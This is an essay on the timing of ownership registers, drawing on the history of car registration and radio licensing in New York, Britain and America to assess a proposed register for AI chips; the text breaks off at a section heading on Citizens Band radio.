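# Registering owners of a technology early or late: lessons from cars, radio, guns, chemicals, drones and computers for AI chips

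## What is an ownership register, and what makes one early or late?

An ownership register is an official record that links identified objects, or a class of objects, to the people or organisations that hold them. Governments keep registers for cars, guns, ships and much else, and have started them at very different stages in a technology's life. New York State began to register cars in 1901. By that September 715 owners had applied, and by the following April the total was 1,566, according to *Time*. By the 1990s the United States had about 150 million registered passenger cars (Grubler 1997, *Time for a Change*). A clerk with a ledger could manage the 1902 list, but a government starting its first register in the 1990s would have had to find 150 million cars that people were already driving.

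Governments now face a similar choice over AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that tracking newly made chips looks considerably easier than tracking chips that sellers have already distributed, and that wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes on the premise that governments may one day want to halt frontier AI development. Many people reject that premise, but the point about tracking does not depend on it. The point applies to registers in general, so we can test it against the history of older technologies by checking whether early registers were cheaper, more complete and easier for owners to accept, and if so, whether timing was the reason.

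### Registers, licences, bans and tax rolls

A register records who holds something. A licence is permission to own or use it, which an authority can refuse or withdraw. The economist Milton Friedman (1962) made this distinction for occupations in *Capitalism and Freedom*. Under registration, people must list their names if they engage in an activity, and the state cannot turn away anyone willing to be listed. Under licensing, a person must first satisfy an authority and risks a fine or jail by practising without its approval. The law on objects makes the same distinction. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Licensing information* explains that in Canada a firearms licence shows that its holder can possess and use firearms, while a registration certificate identifies one firearm and links it to its owner.

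Licensing and registration are often combined. A Canadian, for example, needs a licence before registering a restricted or prohibited firearm. Several systems that people loosely call registers also require a licence, and owners may object to needing permission while caring little about being recorded.

A ban withdraws the right to own something from everyone or nearly everyone. It can take legal effect without a list of holders, though enforcing it may require one. A tax roll is a list of who owes what. Friedman observed that registration is sometimes only a way to collect taxes, and a list can serve that purpose with little information about the objects themselves. To collect a sales tax, for instance, the state needs to identify the shops but not their customers.

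Friedman also thought that registration tends to be the first step towards licensing. His explanation was specific to occupations, where established members of a trade press for stricter entry rules because these keep competitors out. It fits cars poorly, since a driver gains nothing when the state refuses a neighbour a car. It may fit AI chips better, since their largest holders compete with smaller ones and could profit from rules that burden newcomers. He also objected that even plain registration moves a society towards one in which people must report their plans to the authorities, and this broader objection applies to objects of any kind.

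### What a register lists, and what it is for

A register can list objects, owners or transactions. A register of objects, such as a car register, records who owns each unit as it changes hands. The *Glossary, Definitions and Help* of GunPolicy.org, a gun-law library, uses "registration" only for this type of record. A register of owners lists people but doesn't necessarily count their units. Friedman's taxi example is close to this. The authorities list everyone in the taxi business and give each person a number to display in the cab, so a passenger who is robbed only has to remember the number. A register of transactions lists sales, like the transfer book that a licensed gun dealer keeps.

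Each design has a gap. Officials with a list of objects lose track of a unit once somebody removes its serial number. A list of owners may not show whether a person has one unit or a hundred. Sales books omit private resales and everything sold before the books were opened, so they are weakest when a government starts late. Proposals for AI chips combine these designs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a register in which owners or data-centre operators list their chips and the chips' locations, with an update at every sale.

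Governments want these lists for three purposes. One is to find the person responsible after harm occurs. Friedman accepted that police investigating a violent act want to know who had access to firearms, and that registering gun shops may help. Giffords, an American group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, argues that an owner who knows the police can trace a gun may also store it more carefully and think twice before passing it on. How strongly owners respond to this incentive is an empirical question.

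Another purpose is to trace stolen or diverted units. The United States restricts the export of AI chips to China, for example, but smugglers evade the restriction. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. AI chip designers often sell through a server maker, then a distributor, then a reseller, and a chip can disappear at any of these handovers. A record of each transfer would at least show investigators who last reported having the chip.

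The remaining purpose is to make later restrictions enforceable. When New Zealand prohibited many types of firearm in 2019, nobody knew how many of them its residents held. Police estimates ranged from 55,000 to 240,000, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police, but cost blowout* (2020). By February 2020 owners had handed in or modified 61,332 firearms and parts, which is more than the low estimate but only about a quarter of the high one. In *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme*, the country's Office of the Auditor-General could not form a conclusion on the level of compliance.

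These purposes require different levels of coverage, the share of existing units that officials have correctly recorded. Each record has some value for tracing, so a register of half the cars in a city still helps with about half the hit-and-run cases. A later restriction requires something closer to a full count. Barnett warns that even if governments can easily track a large share of AI chips, there may be enough untracked chips for a large, unmonitored training run.

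### How technologies spread

The number of people using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. The sociologist Everett Rogers popularised the study of this pattern in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Hall's *Innovation and Diffusion* (2004) gives two leading explanations. In the first, buyers differ in how much they stand to gain, with most near the average. As the price falls, or the product improves at the same price, the few who gain most buy first, then the many near the average, then the few who gain least. In the second, buyers may all be alike but learn of the product from their neighbours, so adoption spreads like an infection until few people are left who haven't heard of it. Both mechanisms can operate at once.

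A common formula for the curve is the logistic:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here N(t) is the number in use at time t, K is the ceiling, m is the midpoint, when N(t) reaches half the ceiling, and b sets the steepness. Grubler fits this curve to American canals, with a ceiling of about 4,000 miles and a midpoint in 1835. He measures speed by the time a technology takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which is about 4.4/b. This took 31 years for canals and 12 years for the replacement of horses by cars.

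The difference matters a lot to a slow legislature. Suppose a government first discusses a register when a technology stands at 10% of its ceiling, and opens the register six years later. By then, use will have reached about 21% of the ceiling if it grows as canals did, and 50% if it grows as cars did when they replaced horses. Hall's figures for American households vary as widely. Clothes washers took over 40 years to go from a quarter of homes to three-quarters, while video recorders took less than ten. The year a register opens is therefore a poor guide to whether it is early.

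The curve shows the installed stock, which is all usable units on a given date. Sales add to the stock, and scrapping reduces it. The legacy stock is the units that owners already hold on the day registration begins. These units cause most of the difficulty, because a seller can record a new unit at the sale, but someone has to find the owner of an old unit or persuade that owner to come forward.

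Legacy stock wears out at a rate that depends on the object. Catalytic converters, which manufacturers fitted to new cars, spread through the American fleet in twelve years, the same time cars had taken to displace horses. Grubler thinks this is probably because horses and cars both have working lives of about ten to twelve years. A register that began with only new cars would presumably fill at a similar pace, even if no existing owner ever reported. For an object that lasts three generations, the same policy would leave the register incomplete for most of a century.

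### Four ways to be early

"Early" can mean at least four things. The most obvious measure is the share of eventual adopters who already own the technology, since this determines how much of the future stock sellers can still record. But nobody knows at the time how many people will eventually adopt it. Suburban commuting and long-distance travel raised car ownership far above its 1930s level, though an observer in that decade might reasonably have concluded that the market was nearly full because cars had finished replacing horses.

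A government can count, or at least estimate, the number of owners today. That number determines how many parties officials must notify, persuade and, if need be, prosecute. The number of sellers determines how many businesses must record new units. Advanced chips look favourable on this measure if one counts only factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the number of facilities making chips below 14 nanometres, a rough label for modern manufacturing processes, at fewer than two dozen as of 2023, and argues that this makes a chip registry easier to enforce than one for a commodity with many producers. But the distributors and resellers whom Tavenner describes are also sellers, and they are harder to count. Finally, the size of the second-hand market determines how quickly a correct entry goes out of date.

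A technology can be early on one of these measures and late on another. Suppose a machine that prints spare parts comes in a large model for factories and a small one for kitchens. Forty firms together own 100,000 of the factory machines.

| Measure | Factory printer | Kitchen printer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eventual adopters | 40 of 50 firms, or 80%: late | 200,000 of 20 million households, or 1%: early |
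| Number of owners | 40: early | 200,000: late |
| Number of sellers | 2: early | 600 shops: late |
| Second-hand market | 15,000 machines resold a year: late | almost none: early |

For the factory printer, officials could compile a nearly complete list within weeks by writing forty letters. The hard part would be keeping it correct, because 15,000 machines change hands every year. For the kitchen printer, tracking down the 200,000 households that already own one would be expensive and perhaps pointless, since 99% of eventual buyers have not bought one yet and the 600 shops could be required to record them when they do.

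AI chips have a similarly mixed profile. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that fill data centres or Google's own design, the TPU. A cluster is many such chips connected so that they can work on one task. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished product, so the minimum cluster size for registration will determine which of these activities the register covers. The owner of a chip may also not be its user. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the industry, counts the computing power that developers use separately from what they own in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. If a cluster is rented out, an ownership register would lead officials to its owner, who would then have to name the customer. The technology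 still looks early by one measure of how many owners it has. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though this figure doesn't show how many others share the rest.

### What a few cases can establish

The reasons for a register are often weakest when it would be easiest to set up. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known account of this problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, restates his argument that society at first knows too little about a technology's harms to choose the right controls, and by the time it knows enough, people with an interest in the technology resist them. A register avoids part of this dilemma because a state can record owners before it has decided what, if anything, to restrict, though it still has to explain to those owners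 why it wants their names.

The same article gives reasons to doubt that starting late rules out control. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but they did bring the pollution under control, partly because regulators understood the pollutants even where the engines were new. The article also judges that civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge considered a prime example of his dilemma, has a good safety record, partly because its risks are concentrated in a few facilities with competent operators. Both cases involve controlling harm, which is harder than keeping a register, but they suggest that the number of sites and the skill of their operators can matter as much as how early control begins.

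Cars, radio transmitters, guns, chemicals, drones and computers are useful for comparing early and late registers because governments acted at different stages of adoption, and we can partly check the results against statutes, court rulings, audits and official counts. The technologies also differ in ways relevant to chips. Chemicals get used up, guns last for decades, and computers that once filled a room are now sold in ordinary shops. The set is biased toward registers that opened, because even those that failed left much fuller records than those that governments considered but never opened.

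That variety also prevents anyone from isolating timing as a cause. Young technologies tend to have few sellers, few owners and hardly any second-hand trade, so an early register usually has all these advantages at once. Owners may also have received something in return, such as the right to use a public road, and would perhaps have signed up at any date. With six technologies and at least that many plausible causes, several explanations will fit the same outcomes equally well. Comparisons within one technology help because the object stays the same while the date changes, although the country or the political mood often changes too. The cases are more useful for disproving sweeping claims. One late register with high coverage would refute the claim that late registers always fail, and one early register that owners ignored would show that starting early is not enough.

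## Why did car owners accept registration when cars were rare?

The law that required New York's car owners to register with the state also protected them from local restrictions. Governor Benjamin Odell signed it on 25 April 1901, and the New York *Tribune* reported that the news left owners "rejoicing". Fabry (2016), in *This Is Why Cars Have License Plates*, attributes their relief to the local rules that the law overrode. Towns had made their own car regulations, which were hard to follow, and drivers complained that they often had fewer rights on the road than people with horses. The new law stopped local authorities from banning cars from any street, even one they controlled, and from setting speed limits below 8 mph in cities or 15 mph in the country.

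In return, owners had only to register and display their initials on the back of the car in letters at least three inches high. The state supplied no plates, so some owners painted the letters on the bodywork and others fixed metal house letters to a strip of leather or wood. The Henry Ford's *New York License Plate, 1901* is a museum record of one such leather plate, with the letters WCS. Seventeen people had applied by 2 May, a week after the law was signed. Nobody counted the state's cars independently, so we can't calculate a compliance rate from the number of applications. Applications more than doubled between September and April, which could mean that people were buying cars or that existing owners were slow to register.

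Initials identified owners poorly. Two letters allow only 676 combinations, fewer than the 715 people who applied in the first September. A third letter doesn't multiply the usable combinations by 26, because so many names begin with the same few letters. In May 1903 the legislature replaced initials with numbers. According to the Cortland Evening Standard's *Automobile Speed Law* (1903), existing owners had 30 days to file their name and address and the car's maker and factory number, which tied each entry to one car. Anyone who acquired a car later had ten days.

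The newspaper reported that a little over 2,500 people were affected. To fix a basic design fault, the state only had to get these people to fill in a form, and it made little effort to do so. The secretary of state's office said it would issue certificates to those who applied and leave local authorities to tell owners about the law. The legislature also made the law more favorable to owners by requiring towns to allow at least 20 mph on open country roads, though towns could limit drivers to 8 mph near a post office.

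### Britain trades numbers for speed

British car owners at first opposed having to display numbers. In 1901 the Automobile Club, which represented motorists, sent county councils a manifesto signed by 99% of its members, according to Autocar's *Controversy over introduction of numberplates*. The members argued that a number would mark anyone who chose a car over a horse as likely to misbehave, and that "the stigma implied" would put gentlemen off buying cars. The club also invited chief constables to London to try a car and discuss the matter, but most of them still favoured numbers, and one, Captain Drummond, pointed out that constables wore numbers too.

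By 1902 the club had changed its mind. British law limited cars to 12 mph, and MPs had concluded that the existing legislation was "absolutely ineffective". The club told motorists that they had to accept identification or live with the limit. It added that numbers on cars would help the police punish the reckless drivers who were giving the rest a bad name. Many of *Autocar*'s readers still objected. Bertram Blount did not want his private carriage to stand in the station yard "disfigured by a placard proper to a cab", and another correspondent warned that restrictions are easy to pass and take a lifetime to remove.

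A parliamentary debate on 11 June helps to explain the club's decision (Hansard, 1903). Cathcart Wason, who thought there was not one car in his constituency, called cars "slaughtering, stinking engines of iniquity". Another member proposed making it illegal to own a car capable of much more than 15 mph. John Scott Montagu, who had introduced a bill for motorists the year before, accepted identification and asked the government to abolish the 12 mph limit in the same measure. Sir Henry Meysey-Thompson replied that identification was not enough without a speed limit. Given such opposition, owners could hardly expect to avoid new rules, and an identifying number was the mildest measure under discussion.

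The Motor Car Act 1903 gave them roughly the trade they had asked for. It raised the general speed limit to 20 mph, and from 1 January 1904 owners had to register each car with a county council, pay £1 and display its number. Three months later councils had registered 28,073 cars and motorcycles in England and Wales and 1,903 in Scotland, according to Hansard (1905). The minister who gave these figures could not estimate how many vehicles were in use, so the share that was registered is as uncertain in Britain as in New York. Parliament had also set the Act to expire at the end of 1906, which may have reassured those who feared a permanent burden.

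### The complaint of being singled out

American owners also protested where cities imposed numbers on them. When Washington, DC, proposed numbered plates in 1903, Dr French of the National Capital Automobilist Association said the police would "make us suspected criminals and brand us", according to Pinski, a transport researcher. French predicted that the city would next tag every man, woman and child. In 1902 Chicago's city council required drivers to pass an examination and take out a licence. In June 1903 it ordered them to put large numbers on their cars, apparently without conceding anything in return, and a group of drivers went to court.

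Car owners asked for an injunction against Chicago's registration numbers, arguing that the city had exceeded its powers. The Illinois Supreme Court had already ruled, in a case about a bicycle fee, that a city cannot require a licence for something everyone has a right to do, such as travelling on the streets. In *Slade v. City of Chicago*, Judge Tuley (1903) answered that the bicycle fee had been a tax to pay for street repairs, whereas the numbers helped police enforce the speed limit. Sworn statements showed that drivers caught speeding often outran the police. With numbers on cars, an officer could find out who was driving without catching the car.

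Other private vehicles carried no numbers, but Tuley saw no need for them to. He reasoned that the car was "a class unto itself", faster and more dangerous than anything else on the street, and that the council could regulate it separately. He was ruling only on a temporary injunction, so the decision did not settle the question, even in Illinois.

In New York, the claim of unequal treatment was instead about manufacturers and dealers, whom the 1903 law exempted from registering the cars they held in stock. A lower court had struck down the registration section as "class legislation" that violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. In *People v. MacWilliams* (Laughlin, 1904), a unanimous appeals court reversed that decision. Justice Laughlin read the exemption as covering only cars that stayed off the road, so a dealer who wanted to drive one through the streets had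 to register and number it like anyone else. He added that if the law had allowed dealers to drive without numbers, its constitutionality "might well be doubted". The register survived partly because the court was able to read the law as treating everyone on the road alike.

Both judges justified the number by what cars did on public streets. Their reasoning would be much harder to apply to something its owner keeps indoors and never shows anyone.

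The New York ruling also quotes penalties that bear on Friedman's expectation that registration leads to licensing. Under the 1903 law, a driver lost the right to drive for at least two weeks after a first speeding conviction, for a month after a second, and altogether after a third. A person with four convictions could not obtain a certificate. Within two years of opening, the register had therefore acquired some features of a licence. Legislators were worried about speed, and the rivalry within a trade that Friedman blamed played no obvious part.

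### From one ledger to millions of cars

Under the 1903 law, New York's secretary of state listed every owner alphabetically in a book. Growth in the number of cars quickly made that method unworkable. The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) gives 8,000 cars for the whole United States in 1900 and 32,920 in 1903, then 468,500 motor vehicles in 1910 and 9.2 million in 1920. The first figures must be estimates, since no state was registering cars in 1900, but the later growth is not in doubt.

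Owners move house, sell their cars and scrap them, so a register of this size becomes inaccurate unless they keep correcting it. Early American registers gave them little reason to do so. The Federal Highway Administration's *Year in Which Motor Vehicles Were First Registered* (1997) lists roughly 23 states that had begun registering cars by 1905, about 20 of which started with a single registration that lasted indefinitely. They then switched one after another to yearly renewal, including New Jersey in 1906, Massachusetts in 1908 and New York in 1910. Owners who renew confirm their entries each year, and a car that is not renewed has probably left the road or gone to someone else.

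Renewal also brought in money. The Voluntaryist's *A Short History of Highway and Vehicle Regulations*, a libertarian account, quotes a history of American highways, according to which New York's law was at first a means of control and only later a source of sizeable revenue. New York had charged one dollar per car in 1903. In 1920 American states collected about $102 million in registration and licence fees, according to a federal study of road-building funds reported in the Orange County Plain Dealer's *Autos Increase 22 Per Cent in 1920* (1921). That comes to about $11 per vehicle. A state that pays for its roads this way has a strong reason to track down missing owners, and the owners can at least see where the money goes. The British equivalent, a yearly vehicle tax, raised £9.0 billion in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *DVLA accounts 2025-26*.

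Dealers took over much of the clerical work. The National Audit Office (2002) reported that by the early 2000s almost 4,000 British franchised dealers were registering and taxing new vehicles electronically. A new car could therefore be registered before its buyer drove it. Later laws gave owners reasons of their own to keep their papers in order. American states introduced certificates of title, which prove ownership and which buyers and lenders usually ask for. Massachusetts made liability insurance a condition of registration in 1927, and other states and countries adopted compulsory insurance in various forms.

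A change to Britain's vehicle tax shows that this kind of upkeep matters. Until October 2014 drivers displayed a paper disc in the windscreen to show that they had paid the tax, and any unexpired tax passed to the buyer when they sold the car. The government then abolished the disc and made the tax lapse at every sale. The share of vehicles in traffic that were untaxed rose from 0.6% in 2013 to 1.4% in 2015, and the Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* for 2015 attribute most of the increase to these changes. Both took effect on the same day, so we can't tell whether the missing reminder or the new rule on sales contributed more to the rise. Evasion more than doubled even though the register was 110 years old when the rules changed.

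### Evasion, then and now

Drivers began to cheat almost as soon as they had plates. In May 1905, sixteen months after the British Act took effect, the prime minister told Parliament that London's police had acted on "a considerable number" of number-plate frauds, according to Hansard (1905). He was answering a question about a Dublin case in which a motorcycle with a false number had seriously injured a boy. In the United States, Pinski reports, a San Francisco newspaper in 1918 called plate offences "an almost general violation". The worst offenders coated their plates in grease and dust or mounted them far from the tail lights. Police noted in 1919 that drivers often used plates from other cars. When the Automobile Club of Southern California checked vehicles in Los Angeles in 1922, it found one driver in ten breaking the plate laws.

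The best recent measure of compliance comes from Britain, where officials used roadside cameras to read number plates at 269 sites in June and July 2023. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023) estimate that 1.3% of vehicles in traffic were untaxed, and put the total number of untaxed vehicles at 498,000. Untaxed vehicles may still be registered. Among those that officials could match to a record, only about 2% had never had a licence, and more than half had been untaxed for less than two months. Vehicles often went untaxed around a sale. About 22% of untaxed vehicles were between registered keepers, compared with 1% of taxed ones.

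A second official figure comes closer to measuring coverage. The Department for Transport's *Motor Vehicles* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, states that officials could trace a keeper for 49.3 million of the 52.9 million vehicles on the British database. Motor traders held about 2.9 million of the rest, which may legitimately have no registered keeper. This leaves roughly 740,000 vehicles, or 1.4% of the database, with no keeper that officials could trace.

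Neither figure measures how many drivers use somebody else's number. The roadside survey can't detect cloned plates, which copy a valid number from another vehicle. *Ghosts on the road* (2025), an inquiry by the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, warned that illegal plates were helping organised criminals to travel undetected. Auto Express' *Ghost number plates are allowing criminals and terrorists to travel undetected* gives the group's estimate that as many as one vehicle in 15 has a non-compliant plate. Not all of these are clones or plates treated to defeat cameras, so one in 15 is an upper limit for deliberate evasion. Even when a register lists the right keeper for nearly every car, a false plate can lead police to the wrong person.

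No one seems to know what closing the remaining gap would cost, either. The National Audit Office's *DVLA accounts 2024-25* found high compliance with the vehicle tax, but also found that the agency in charge did not fully understand whether its enforcement was cost-effective.

### Was early timing the reason?

Car registers opened early and still cover nearly every car, but the early start does not explain why owners consented. Having few cars to register made it easier to start and let New York replace a bad identifier with little difficulty. Yet cars were also rare in London in 1901 and in Washington and Chicago in 1903, and organised owners in all three cities objected to having their cars numbered. New York's owners welcomed a law that protected them from local bans, and the British club accepted registration once it could hope for a higher speed limit. Owners' reactions fit the terms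 they were offered better than the date, though the evidence, from clubs and newspapers, covers little of what quieter owners thought.

Timing may have mattered indirectly, by making the bargain possible. In 1901 almost no voters owned a car and a town could ban cars with little political risk, so owners had good reason to value protection from such bans. By the early 1920s Americans had more than ten million vehicles, and few towns would have risked a general ban. A state opening its first register then would have had less protection to offer. It could presumably have offered better roads instead, but no state started that late, so it is unclear whether that would have been enough.

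Car registers probably stayed complete more because of how people use cars than because of when registration began. Most of a car's usefulness comes from driving it on public roads, where police, cameras and injured pedestrians can read its plate. An owner with a false plate therefore runs a small risk of detection on every journey, while someone who keeps an unregistered object in a cupboard does not.

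Cars also wear out, so the vehicles that New Yorkers registered in 1901 add nothing to the coverage of a modern register, which depends on dealers recording new cars and keepers reporting sales. Based on Grubler's figures for how long cars last, a register opened in 1920 for new cars only would have covered most cars in use by the early 1930s. Governments that started early avoided those years of partial coverage.

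American states don't provide a proper test of a late start, because even the slow ones began before most of the cars they would eventually have to register had been built. About 36 states had a register by 1910. Colorado, Idaho, Kansas, Montana and Wyoming waited until 1913 and also ended up with working registers. The country had 1.26 million vehicles by then, less than 5% of the number on the road in 1929.

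## How did radio licensing fare before and after transmitters became cheap?

Cars display their registration numbers on the road, but a radio transmitter can sit in an attic, and an inspector usually has to find it by listening for its signal. Until late 1912 Americans could set up a transmitter wherever they liked, and the equipment was simple enough for schoolchildren to build. According to White's *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)*, Chicago alone had an estimated 800 amateur stations by 1910. Some amateurs told Boston's naval station to "beat it" when it complained of interference.

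The sinking of the Titanic in April 1912 added to the pressure for a law, and Congress passed the Radio Act that August. The act required licences for most transmitters and for the people who operated them. By then the country had about 400 ships with radio, nearly 100 commercial stations and several thousand amateur stations, according to the New York Times' *New Rules For Wireless* (1912). Licensing therefore began when thousands of transmitters were already in use, many of them in private homes.

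Until then, the Bureau of Navigation had employed a handful of inspectors to check ships' radios. It now had four months to prepare for the whole country. According to the *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Navigation* (Chamberlain 1912), the money came through on 26 August, candidates sat an examination on 25 September, and the new inspectors reached their posts by 18 November, less than four weeks before the Act took effect. Chamberlain, the commissioner, conceded that the bureau could not apply the law in the interior states before 1913.

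Amateurs lost most of the wavelengths they had been using. The Act confined nearly all of them to 200 metres, where their signals had a limited range. But some earlier bills would have abolished amateur transmitters, so a legal place on the air was a gain, much as protection from local bans had been for car owners who accepted number plates. Licensed stations also received official call signs in place of the ones amateurs had made up, and selected stations could get special licences for better wavelengths. But this legal protection was limited. In 1915 readers in the western states told a hobby magazine that officials were closing amateur stations indiscriminately, and The Electrical Experimenter's *Amateur Wireless Plants Closed by Government* (1915) objected that most of the stations powerful enough to cause trouble had registered.

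Many owners wanted a licence. White quotes a report that applicants crowded the examination office at the Brooklyn Navy Yard every day. Others went without one for years. In July 1913 an inspector toured Newport, Rhode Island, and told unlicensed owners to shut down until they had licences. A few years later an inspector found a telegrapher in Stamford, Connecticut, using a call sign he had made up. The inspector gave him a temporary licence and told him he could get a permanent one by filling in a form. The man kept transmitting without applying, and a court fined him $5 plus costs.

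Nobody knows what share of owners complied. Electronics Notes' *Ham Radio Operation During & After First World War* reports that amateur numbers fell after the Act and then rose to over 6,000 by 1917. The initial fall could mean that people gave up the hobby or that they carried on without telling anyone. The Federal Radio Commission's *FRC Annual Report Fiscal Year 1932* (1932) reports 30,374 amateur stations in June 1932, so Congress had acted when there were perhaps a tenth or a fifth as many. Most of the later amateurs therefore entered a hobby in which a licence was already normal.

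### Britain's list and the telegram of August 1914

Britain began licensing radio eight years before the United States, when there was hardly anyone to license. Under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 1904, anyone who wanted to experiment with wireless had to apply to the Post Office. The minister in charge, Lord Stanley, told MPs that he wanted to make experiments "as easy as possible", and exempted experimenters from any rent or royalty (Hansard, 1904). Parliament also gave the Act an expiry date, as it had the Motor Car Act the year before.

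Few people in Britain applied for radio licences at first. *World at their Fingertips*, a history of British amateur radio (Clarricoats, 1967), reports that the Post Office received 130 applications in 1905-06 and granted 104. The number of licences rose from 258 in March 1912 to 942 a year later and 1,963 in 1914. Lord Stanley had assured experimenters that they would only have to register, but in 1913 the Post Office began to charge a guinea for each new licence and ask for scientific qualifications.

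This looks like the drift from registration to licensing that Friedman expected, and existing owners helped it along. The new London Wireless Club objected to the fee, but it favoured limiting licences to genuine experimenters. It offered to certify applicants' qualifications, and the Post Office accepted. Amateurs had no customers to lose to newcomers, but each newcomer added to the interference on the air they shared.

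In autumn 1913 the London retailer Gamage's published a directory with the names and addresses of 405 transmitting stations and 360 receiving stations, so anyone who consulted it, including the state, could find out where many of the stations were. On 1 August 1914, three days before Britain entered the First World War, the Post Office sent a telegram to every licence holder. Citing the terms of the licence, it ordered them to "remove at once your aerial wires and dismantle your apparatus" and told them an officer would call shortly.

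With a list of about 2,000 addresses, the government could shut down amateur radio without first having to search for the equipment. Officials needed no new law to send the telegram because it relied on a condition that owners had accepted when they took out their licences. This is a real precedent for owners who fear that lists make seizure possible, although amateurs did return to the air after the war.

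The list couldn't identify people who had never applied, so the government needed a wider rule to cover them and other ways to find them. A wartime regulation in The Gazette, the official journal, prohibited anyone from buying, selling or possessing transmitting apparatus or its components without the Postmaster General's written permission. In February 1915 an MP asked whether the government was sure it controlled every station able to reach the enemy, and suggested teaching the public how to search for secret ones. The Postmaster General replied that he was satisfied with the steps taken to detect them (Hansard (1915)).

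The United States closed its amateur stations when it entered the war in April 1917. The ban also covered receivers, according to the website United States Early Radio History. The 1912 Act had licensed only transmitters, so the government had to enforce the ban on receivers without a list of their owners, a problem Britain had avoided.

### The American restart of 1927

The drafters of the 1912 Act had not foreseen broadcasting, which put the Act under strain. *Shake Hands With the "R. I."* (Pyle, 1924), a former inspector's account, describes offices flooded with letters from listeners who blamed local amateurs for any noise on their sets. Congress would not pay for monitoring equipment, so inspectors bought their own and listened at night after a full day's work. They did have the broadcasters' names and addresses, so when the Commerce Department reallocated the broadcast wavelengths,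 they wrote to each station in their districts and called in licences for amendment. Pyle says interference between stations eased immediately.

Licensing worked only as long as stations cooperated. Chamberlain had praised the 1912 Act for stating its rules in the statute and leaving officials little discretion. In 1926 a federal court held that the Act therefore gave the Commerce Department no power to hold Zenith, a Chicago broadcaster, to its assigned wavelength. The government's lawyers reached the same view that July. Stations could then change wavelength as they pleased, and new ones could start up on wavelengths already in use. White, in *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)*, describes the result as "near-chaos".

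Officials still knew who the broadcasters were, and new stations still applied for licences. But officials had lost the power to refuse or limit a licence, which in effect reduced the licensing system to a register that could not stop two stations from using the same wavelength.

The Radio Act of 1927 created the Federal Radio Commission and made every broadcaster apply again. Holders of old licences had 60 days' grace, after which transmitting without the Commission's authority was illegal. Applicants also had to give up any claim to own a wavelength. Broadcasting was already several years old, with a large audience and some powerful companies, so the new licensing system came late by most standards. It nevertheless lasted, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over the Commission's powers in 1934, still licenses broadcasters.

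Licensing was manageable because there were few broadcasters, roughly 700 in 1927 and only 747 by 1938, according to the FCC (1938). Each had a fixed site and had to identify itself to attract an audience, so one that ignored the new law would have been easy to spot. Owners also had a strong commercial reason to apply. Usable wavelengths were scarce, a station that shared its channel with a nearby rival was nearly worthless, and only the Commission could keep the rival away. In 1938 owners still had to renew their licenses every six months, which kept the records current.

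The restart is weaker evidence about technologies whose owners are unknown, because the Commission did not have to find anyone and could probably have reached every broadcaster by post. It does suggest that a government can impose a much stricter system on existing owners fairly late, if they are few and want something only the government can give.

### Citizens Band outgrows its licence

Citizens Band (CB) is a short-distance two-way radio service for the general public. The FCC created a citizens' radio service in 1945 and required licences from the start, but suitable sets were expensive and few people bought them. In 1958 it opened a new class of the service, which became known as CB, on frequencies that allowed cheaper equipment. According to Walker's *Rebel Convoys*, the FCC took these channels from radio amateurs, who warned that the result would be a giant party line.

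The Detroit News' *C B Radio* (1976), an article written from the FCC's point of view, gives 38,611 licences for 1958. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975) that licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of 1975. The FCC estimated that these covered almost 6 million transmitters. Because one licence could cover several sets, even with perfect records officials would have known who owned CB radios but could not have identified the individual radios.

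Applications then rose sharply. The FCC was receiving about 200,000 a month in 1975, by Walker's account, and 600,000 a month in early 1976, according to the Detroit News. A records request from the FCC (1977) put the rate at a million a month. GAO had found in 1975 that an examiner could spend an average of only two minutes on each form. At that speed, examining 600,000 applications a month would take 20,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 125 people, not counting time spent opening mail or correcting addresses.

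Many buyers went on the air without a licence rather than wait months for permission to use a radio they had already paid for. In 1976 the FCC introduced a temporary permit that allowed people to start transmitting as soon as they had posted their application. This removed one reason to break the law, but the FCC could no longer use the licence to control who went on the air. Its records were also inaccurate. It was holding between 5,000 and 6,000 paid-for applications that it could not return because the applicants had moved or given a wrong address.

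The licence fee does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In early 1975 the FCC cut the fee for a five-year licence from $20 to $4, and it later stopped charging. According to Walker, people who had ignored the licence continued to ignore it. Lower fees may still have persuaded some owners to apply, but the cuts came during a craze, so their effect cannot be separated from that of the surge in sales.

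The number of owners without a licence is even less clear. GAO wrote that no reliable figures existed, and the available estimates cover different groups of people.

| Group | Share without a licence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Serious rule-breakers, as the FCC estimated | about one-third | GAO |
| All rule-breakers, in other estimates | 50% to 80% | GAO |
| Operators of CB-equipped trucks that the FCC inspected | nearly 57% | GAO |
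| All users in the mid-1970s | at least half | Walker |

Only the truck figure comes from direct inspection, and truckers had unusual reasons to avoid identification. With 1.5 million licensees in June 1975, there would have been about 750,000 unlicensed operators if one-third of all operators lacked a licence, and 6 million if 80% did. The compliance rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 67%, and the FCC had no way to narrow it down.

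### Why an early start did not save it

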